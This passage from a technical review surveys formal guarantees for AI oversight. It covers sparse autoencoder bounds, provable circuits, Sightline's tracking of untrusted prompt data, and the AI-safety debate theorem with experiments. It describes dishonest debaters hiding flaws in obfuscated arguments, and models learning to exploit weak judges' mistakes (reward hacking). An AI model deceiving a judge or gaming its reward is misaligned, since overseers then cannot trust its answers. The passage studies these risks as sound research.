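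Retraining worsened the median bound close to the original sentence, raising it from 11 to 30 in boxes that reached 0.01 in every direction. In boxes that reached 0.1, it lowered the bound from 320 to 95. The retrained autoencoder seems to reconstruct the original activations less accurately but to lose accuracy more slowly as they change.

### How many features provably stay

A small δ would not by itself guarantee that the same features stay in the top K. To bound the overlap, Ladner and Althoff rank features by their value before the ReLU, W₁x + b₁. This formula is linear, so interval arithmetic gives each feature's exact range over the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top K if fewer than K others can reach its lowest value.

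For example, let K be 2 and suppose four features have these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest | Highest | Others that can reach its lowest value | Certain to stay in the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | B | Yes |
| B | 3 | 6 | A, C | No |
| C | 2 | 4 | A, B | No |
| D | 0 | 1 | A, B, C | No |

Now suppose that S of the original K features are certain to stay. In the worst case, K − S new features replace all the others. The two lists then share S features and contain K + (K − S) different ones between them, so the overlap is at least

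S/(2K − S).

For K = 20 and S = 3, this is 3/37, or about 0.08. With S = 2 it is about 0.05.

Ladner and Althoff obtained roughly these values. Even after retraining the autoencoder, they could prove only that two or three of the top 20 features stay in the top 20. The calculation is conservative because it assumes that all competing features reach their highest values at the same point, which may be impossible. The top 20 is also an odd measure for the retrained autoencoder, which had an average of only 14 active features per sentence, so the list usually includes inactive features.

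Ladner and Althoff think the model is largely responsible for the low overlap. GPT-2 changes its prediction of the next word for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should change when the model does. But the prediction stays the same for the other 79%, and a prediction can flip because two words were nearly tied. Li and colleagues' attacks changed the features but hardly affected the model's activations, which suggests that the autoencoders are partly responsible. Researchers could separate the two causes by measuring the overlap for actual paraphrases and comparing those that change the model's activations a lot with those that barely change them.

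### The part that Lean checked

The paper's soundness proposition states that whenever the procedure accepts a value of δ, the mismatch is at most δ everywhere in the box. The proof assumes that the underlying verifier, a MATLAB toolbox called CORA, is sound, and shows that the steps Ladner and Althoff added for stand-ins, such as merging the two matrices, never lose a possible value. AI tools wrote formal proofs for the added steps, and Lean checked those proofs.

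CORA computed the numbers in machine arithmetic, and Lean did not check them, whereas TorchLean's checker recomputed the numbers for its six MNIST queries from a certificate. Rounding is unlikely to matter much when the bounds are this loose. A mistake in CORA's code, or in the code that exported the weights from Python to MATLAB, is a more serious possibility. The formal proof is still useful because merging matrices to save time can invalidate a bound without causing an obvious error.

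### From one layer to the whole model

Each box is built from the activations of a sample of paraphrases, so the bound does not apply to a paraphrase whose activations fall outside the box. To cover every paraphrase, the verifier would have to start with a set containing all of them and compute how each layer transforms it, but the resulting sets become too wide to be informative.

Ladner and Althoff propose to verify the layers one at a time and then connect them. If every possible output from one layer's box fits inside the next layer's box, through to the last layer, the separate bounds together cover the whole model. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five in layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them from 0.1 to 0.5 in every direction raised the median bound for the original autoencoder from 320 to 51,200. Retraining the model so that its layers spread activations less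 would help, but a developer would have to be willing to change the model for the sake of the proof.

Even a perfect chain would not show that the labels are correct. δ-equivalence limits the numerical error, while the label "mold growth" is a language model's summary of some example texts. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that autoencoders trained on models with random weights get scores for label fit similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained models. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, also discuss absorption, in which specific features activate in place of a general feature on some inputs. A feature labelled "pathogens" might then fail to activate on a text about anthrax because a separate anthrax feature activates instead, and the reconstruction could still be excellent. An autoencoder may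 also have no feature at all for the danger the auditor is looking for.

### Average loss and repeated training

Guarantees about averages are easier to obtain. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. They bound the original model's average loss by the sum of the patched model's loss, the measured gap between the two, and allowances for features missing from a calibration sample and for the finite test set.

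For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the loss on held-out text was 5.3 bits per token for the original model and 6.2 for the patched model. With 10,000 test sequences, the bound obtained through the patched model was 7.9. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model gives a tighter bound of 5.5, so the patched model isn't needed just to bound the loss. It is used to test whether the autoencoder keeps enough information for an informative bound. The standard is lenient, since Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count any bound below 17 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, as informative. For layers 4 to 16, the bound would not fall below 17 bits even with unlimited test data.

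Later layers did better here, whereas Ladner and Althoff's bounds got worse with depth. The two results are compatible because Ladner and Althoff measure the error in the layer where it arises, but an error in an early layer also passes through the rest of the model, which can amplify it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found strong amplification in Llama-3-8B's early layers, but depth made much less difference to their bounds in GPT-2.

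A second training run of a sparse autoencoder might produce different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two runs give nearly the same features under three conditions. Both autoencoders must reconstruct almost every input accurately, features that are active together must point in clearly different directions, and the data must contain enough different combinations of features.

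They also measured how well the condition on directions holds for Pythia-160M, a small language model. Their measurement averages over directions, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst one. A training penalty improved the average from 0.183 to 0.114 (0 is ideal), yet the overlap between the active features of two runs fell from 0.63 to 0.53. With 40 features active at a time, the number of shared features fell from about 31 to about 28. This is consistent with the theorem, because the reconstruction error was far from negligible, but it suggests that the measured condition is not what limits stability in this model.

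### Provable circuits in vision models

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) analyses the network's own parts rather than stand-ins for them. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to account for its behaviour on some task. To test a circuit, researchers fix all the other components at a constant, such as 0, and compare the outputs with the full network's, normally on a handful of inputs.

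Hadad and colleagues instead join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier tries to prove that their scores for the correct class stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small region. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components in order, removing each one if the verifier can prove that the remaining components still match the full network within that tolerance. Each circuit in the experiments covers small regions around three images.

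| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each, but most of them failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits hold everywhere in it and are only slightly larger. Fixing the other components at 0 is somewhat arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues also let those components take any values they could have for images in a region. Circuits found by fixing components at 0 or at their average passed this test 33% to 63% of the time.

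Searching for a circuit by removing components one at a time can leave it larger than necessary. For example, if a network adds x₂, x₁ and −x₁, removing either of the last two changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues proved that the search cannot stop at such a circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they gave conditions that guarantee this property.

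Their guarantee connects to the real network more directly than Ladner and Althoff's does, because it runs from input to output and every point in a region of pixel values is an input the network could receive. But the digit network has only 10,479 weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2, and no proof assistant checked the verifier or its results.

The circuits also become less informative as the guarantee covers larger changes to the input. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed change to each pixel from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proved circuit for digits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. In the taxiing network, the circuit needed 7.9 of the 8 components on average even at a change of 0.01.

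## Safety theorems about data flow and debate between models

Most language models in use are part of a larger system, in which a program fills in the prompt and acts on the answer, or another model checks the work. Theorems about such systems have premises about how the parts behave on real inputs. Xu and colleagues tested several of the premises behind Sightline, their tool for finding which parts of a prompt affect a model's output. Debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, has had a theorem and a Lean proof since 2023, but experiments have hardly tested that theorem's premises.

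### Following untrusted text through a model

Suppose an email assistant puts a user's request and a web page into a prompt. A security tool labels the web page as untrusted, and a rule blocks any email whose text depends on untrusted data. In ordinary software, the tool can follow the data through the code, but a language model has no such code, so tools often assume that every input affects every output. In Xu and colleagues' data, this assumption is wrong for 12–14% of the inputs, and each mistake spreads an unnecessary label through the rest of the program.

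Sightline removes some of these labels by looking at attention. In a simplified head that handles single numbers, the output is o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the attention to position i and vᵢ is the value there. A tiny change to the input at position s changes its value by Δv and its attention score by Δg. The head's output then changes by about

aₛ(Δv + (vₛ − o)Δg).

Both terms contain aₛ, so input that the head ignores has almost no effect on it.

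The routing bound extends this argument to a whole transformer. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so any influence on the output must follow a chain of attention weights. The theorem gives each position a number θ, which starts at 1 for the input in question and at 0 everywhere else. In each layer, a position's new θ is its old θ times a constant, plus the θ of each earlier position times the attention weight on that position and another constant. The constants limit how much the model's weights can amplify a change. The output's sensitivity to the input never exceeds the final θ, and is zero if no chain of attention connects them.

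The same bound limits how much information the next word carries about Gaussian noise added to the input's internal representation. For noise of small variance σ², the limit is about σ²κθ²/2, where κ depends on the model and on how certain it is of the next word.

These results concern tiny changes, and a larger change can have a different effect. Suppose a head gives an input the score 20u, where u is −1 or 1 depending on the text, and gives another position the score 0. When u is −1, the attention to the input is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the bound is close to zero. If different text made u equal 1, the attention would rise to almost 1 and could reverse the output. Weak attention therefore doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant. An input that gets strong attention may also have no effect on the output, because another head may cancel it.

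In the experiments, no input affected the output while receiving only faint attention. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, each of the 11,746 inputs that affected the output received at least 1% of the attention from at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads.

### Calibrating the miss rate

Sightline trains a simple classifier on the attention from each head, which gives every input a score. It then removes the label from inputs that score below a cutoff. To miss at most 1% of the real dependences, it sets the cutoff as follows:

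1. Collect labelled examples from many families of software repositories, say 1,000.
2. Draw one real dependence at random from each family.
3. Sort the 1,000 scores and use the tenth lowest as the cutoff.

If a new family is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, so the chance that it falls below the cutoff is at most 10/1,001, just under 1%. With fewer than 99 families, the method can guarantee a 1% limit only by keeping every label.

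This guarantee on misses would hold for any score, even a random number, but a random score would remove only about 1% of the unnecessary labels. The routing bound is a reason to look at attention, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

Xu and colleagues proved all 13 of their results in Lean, using only its three standard axioms. The assumptions enter in different ways:

| Assumption | Status in Lean | Support outside Lean |
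|---|---|---|
| Only attention moves information between positions, and all parts are differentiable | Derived for any stack of standard transformer layers with differentiable parts | True by design for three of the four models |
| The noise is Gaussian, and a linear approximation is accurate near the recorded input | Premise of the information bound | Describes a thought experiment, since real text changes by whole words |
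| Repository families are exchangeable | Premise of the calibration theorem | Miss rates near 1% on new families |
| The labels used for calibration are correct | Not part of the proof | Agreement between labellers, and planted values |

The fourth model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, has attention in only 4 of its 42 layers. Another 21 are Mamba2 layers, which pass information through a running memory. An input can erase information about earlier text from that memory without this appearing in any attention weight, so the routing bound doesn't cover the whole model.

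To fit Sightline, Xu and colleagues used 8,105 pairs of an input and an output from open-source Python projects. They tested it on 2,103 other repository families, with about 4,900 pairs per model. Calibrated for a miss rate of 1%, it missed about 1% of the real dependences and removed these shares of the unnecessary labels:

| Model | Sightline | Best of seven other methods | Sightline, calibrated on the older collection |
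|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% | 56.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% | 43.8% |

The last column is the best evidence for the exchangeability premise, because the miss rate stayed near 1% even though the calibration data came from a different collection.

The labels are a weaker point. Three language models labeled whether each output depended on each input, and their agreement before discussion was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Because most inputs affect the output, this means that two of the models disagreed on roughly 5% of input-output pairs, several times the miss rate guaranteed for Sightline. Discussion and majority voting presumably removed some of the errors. Xu and colleagues also planted unique values in prompts and found 476 outputs that repeated them word for word.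 Sightline reported all 476, but a copied value is an easy case. The inputs were also partly invented, because a language model filled in values that the programs would normally receive while running.

The guaranteed miss rate is an average, and the rate is higher for some kinds of output. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B with a guaranteed rate of 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of the dependences in the fifth of cases where the model was most confident. Calibrating each fifth separately fixes this particular problem.

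In a test on AI agents under attack, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and, under a strict policy, let none of 34 malicious actions through. But the attacks came from an existing benchmark and did not target Sightline. Like a bound from held-out data, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for wording that Sightline scores low.

### Statistical claims as hypotheses

Lean often checks only what follows from a statistical claim. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) studies coding agents that repeatedly revise their own work. It assumes that each round raises the expected quality by some amount and that quality cannot exceed 1. The total gain therefore cannot exceed the difference between the starting quality and 1. For example, an agent that starts at 0.4 can gain at least 0.05 per round for at most 12 rounds.

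The paper adds two assumptions about agents whose model stays fixed: rewriting the surrounding tools and tests can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach, and the model's weights still impose some final ceiling. Both are explicit hypotheses in the Lean code. The paper proposes an experiment to test the first but doesn't run it. The available data do not settle the matter. Across 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next, but it also fell in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools.

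One of their theorems is that a majority vote among agents solves every task exactly when fewer than half of the agents fail on each task. This condition is easy to measure, and it was false in a test with 30 runs of models from one family. On 23 of 55 programming tasks, at least half of the runs failed. The proof takes little more than counting, and the measurement makes the theorem informative.

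In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) instead states such assumptions as named axioms, including `IIDSamples` for independent draws from the same distribution. He also measured how often a condition behind one of his certificates holds. The certificate concerns search systems that represent text as lists of numbers, and the condition is that changing a text's meaning moves these numbers further than rewording it does. This held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short, deliberately difficult queries.

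### The debate theorem

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who could not have solved the problem alone picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Their mathematical model gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need far more computation than any real model could perform.

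Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed this assumption for a large class of tasks in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They represent a task as a computation with T steps, some of which require a human judgement. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, where a person might have to judge whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. People disagree about such questions, so each one has some probability of being answered "yes". The full computation must give the right answer with probability above 2/3.

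The computation must also be stable, meaning that if every human probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer "yes" changes by less than Kε. The theorem then guarantees an honest debater at least a 3/5 chance of winning against any opponent, however powerful. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to K²T log T. The number of human judgements the judge needs grows with K² but not with T, so for the same K, a task with a million steps needs no more human judgements than a task with a thousand.

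In the Lean version the debaters are called Alice and Bob. Alice claims that the answer is yes, and they go through the computation one step at a time. A round about the flawed study might go like this:

1. Alice states that 75% of people would call the study flawed.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.62 and 0.81. They add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, 0.43. The result is random as long as one of them is honest.
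3. Since 0.43 is below 0.75, the debate continues as if the judgement had been "flawed".
4. Bob can challenge Alice's 75%. The judge then puts this one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never challenges, the last step of the computation decides the debate.

Stability matters because Alice could misstate every estimate by an amount too small for Bob to challenge safely. The protocol uses K to set an allowed error small enough that these misstatements together change the final probability by less than 1/150. The remaining error comes from unlucky samples. An honest Alice wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63. A dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

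The number of human judgements is constant but large. For K = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million answers to the challenged question. Much of this comes from loose constants in the formula. About two thousand answers would be enough to detect errors of three percentage points, and errors of that size could not overturn a two-thirds majority when K = 1.

A large K is a more fundamental problem. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 100 clauses are, and people accept each clause with probability 0.999. The whole contract passes with probability 0.90. Lowering each probability by 0.01 reduces this to 0.33, so K is at least 57. Even ignoring constant factors, the judge would need more than 57² = 3,249 judgements, whereas asking about every clause takes 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use contracts as a motivating example because a single misplaced comma can be expensive.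 Their simpler theorem covers this case if everyone always gives the same answer to the same question. Bob then only has to point to one wrong step, and the judge checks it.

### What the Lean proof covers

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced the Lean proof on the same date as the paper. He described the theorem as fairly simple and the project as partly a way to learn Lean 4. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the proof covers the protocol's correctness. It measures running time only by counting requests for judgements and leaves out memory use.

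The Lean proof differs from the paper in other details. It takes the random numbers from outside the debate, so it does not cover how Alice and Bob produce them together. Some constants are different, and according to the paper, readers should trust the Lean ones. The Lean definition of stability is slightly less demanding, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

The Lean theorem gives a success probability of 3/5 for whichever debater is honest. This matches the paper, where a dishonest Alice has a 2/5 chance of winning. Irving explained to Kevin Buzzard that the probability only needs to be above 1/2, because repeating the debate can raise it. A majority vote over about 130 independent debates would raise it to 99%.

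Stability is a premise of the theorem, while the assumptions about the judge are part of its definitions. The judge draws answers from the same source of human judgement that defines the right answer. Individual answers can vary at random, but the judge cannot be systematically wrong, because the average human answer is correct by definition. The answers must also be independent, so they cannot come from asking one person the same question a thousand times. Honest debaters have access to the same source, so in practice they must predict human answers very accurately. For K = 1, the paper's proof requires estimates within about 0.1 percentage points.

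Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how to handle judges who are wrong on some set of questions as an open problem. Their theorem proves that an honest strategy exists and usually wins, but it doesn't show whether training would produce debaters who play it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The honest debater in this theorem can carry out all T steps and compare them with the opponent's. But many interesting claims have no argument that a model could check in full. For these claims, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that nobody can locate.

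Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows Bob that it isn't. Alice divides her claim into two parts, that there are no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and keeps dividing whichever part Bob challenges. At least one part is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement and lose. (Here the judge could simply accept Bob's test, but many claims have no such shortcut.)

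*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability. To continue, Alice has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low.

For example, suppose a conclusion depends on 100 smaller claims, one of which is false. If Bob gives each claim a probability of 99%, he can give the conclusion a probability of about 37% without knowing which claim is false. Alice can't easily exploit his estimates if she doesn't know either.

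But an honest Alice, whose 100 claims are all true, could face the same estimates. Each is only one percentage point too low, an error a judge would struggle to detect, but together these errors cause a true conclusion to be rejected. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore again requires stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on such small differences.

One way to get stability is to support each smaller claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Three independent sources that are each right 90% of the time give a majority that is right 97.2% of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty dataset, the figure can stay at 90%. As *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out, the 2025 paper acknowledges that the protocol cannot verify this independence by asking for more judgements. *How to Avoid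 Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The clearest gains from debate came when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. The gains were small or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence.

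In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

| Format | Correct before | Correct after |
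|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and their final scores differ by only nine points. Judging by the percentages, the groups probably had about 92 and 80 people, so a nine-point difference could easily be chance. An accuracy of 57.6% on a two-option question is also not much better than guessing. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing, while voting did better.

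### Experiments with model judges

In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to the theorem's idea of checking a single step. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic chose whether to agree with the solution. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had done any checking of their own, a result from the researchers' post on the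 experiment, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Solver and critic / judge | Change with critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

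In one successful case, a program had to construct a tree with n points and a given sum of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2n − 1, so a sum of 3 is impossible for 3 points. The judge confirmed this and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic.

In one failure, the critic correctly stated that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The judge wrongly rejected this, replying that the program treated 0 as a special case, but it had no line that did so. The critic had found the exact mistake, which is all that the simpler debate theorem requires of Bob.

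Further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts. They might matter more when developers use the judge's decisions as a training signal, because models can then learn to exploit its mistakes. Arcadia Alignment imitated this by generating many solutions and choosing the ones that a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most effective criticisms gave no significant further benefit. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, which Arcadia Alignment suggests may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence from actual training that debate makes models exploit a model judge less than the standard method does.

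### Measuring the theorem's premises

None of these experiments measures the premises of the debate theorem. Carro and colleagues measured verdicts on whole debates, which combine the judge's mistakes with the debaters' failures to find the right point. Elasky and colleagues' checking rates show how often a judge tried to verify something, not how often it was right about a single disputed step. Their failed case shows that such errors happen, but not how often.

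A more direct experiment could use long solutions with known mistakes. Researchers would show many judges one step at a time, with the information the protocol allows, and record how often the majority is wrong. They could also ask the debaters to predict what share of judges would accept each step, then compare those predictions with the results. To estimate K, they could vary the probabilities of individual judgements and measure how much the final answer changes. This would give only a lower bound, since K must hold for every possible change, but that could be enough to show that a task is too unstable for the theorem to be useful.

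These measurements need questions with known answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is a post about protocols that tolerate human error on a small fraction ε of questions. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment when many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with. Researchers could measure ε on questions they can check, but they would have to assume that it is no higher elsewhere, and a debater trying to win has an incentive to steer the argument toward questions that people get wrong.
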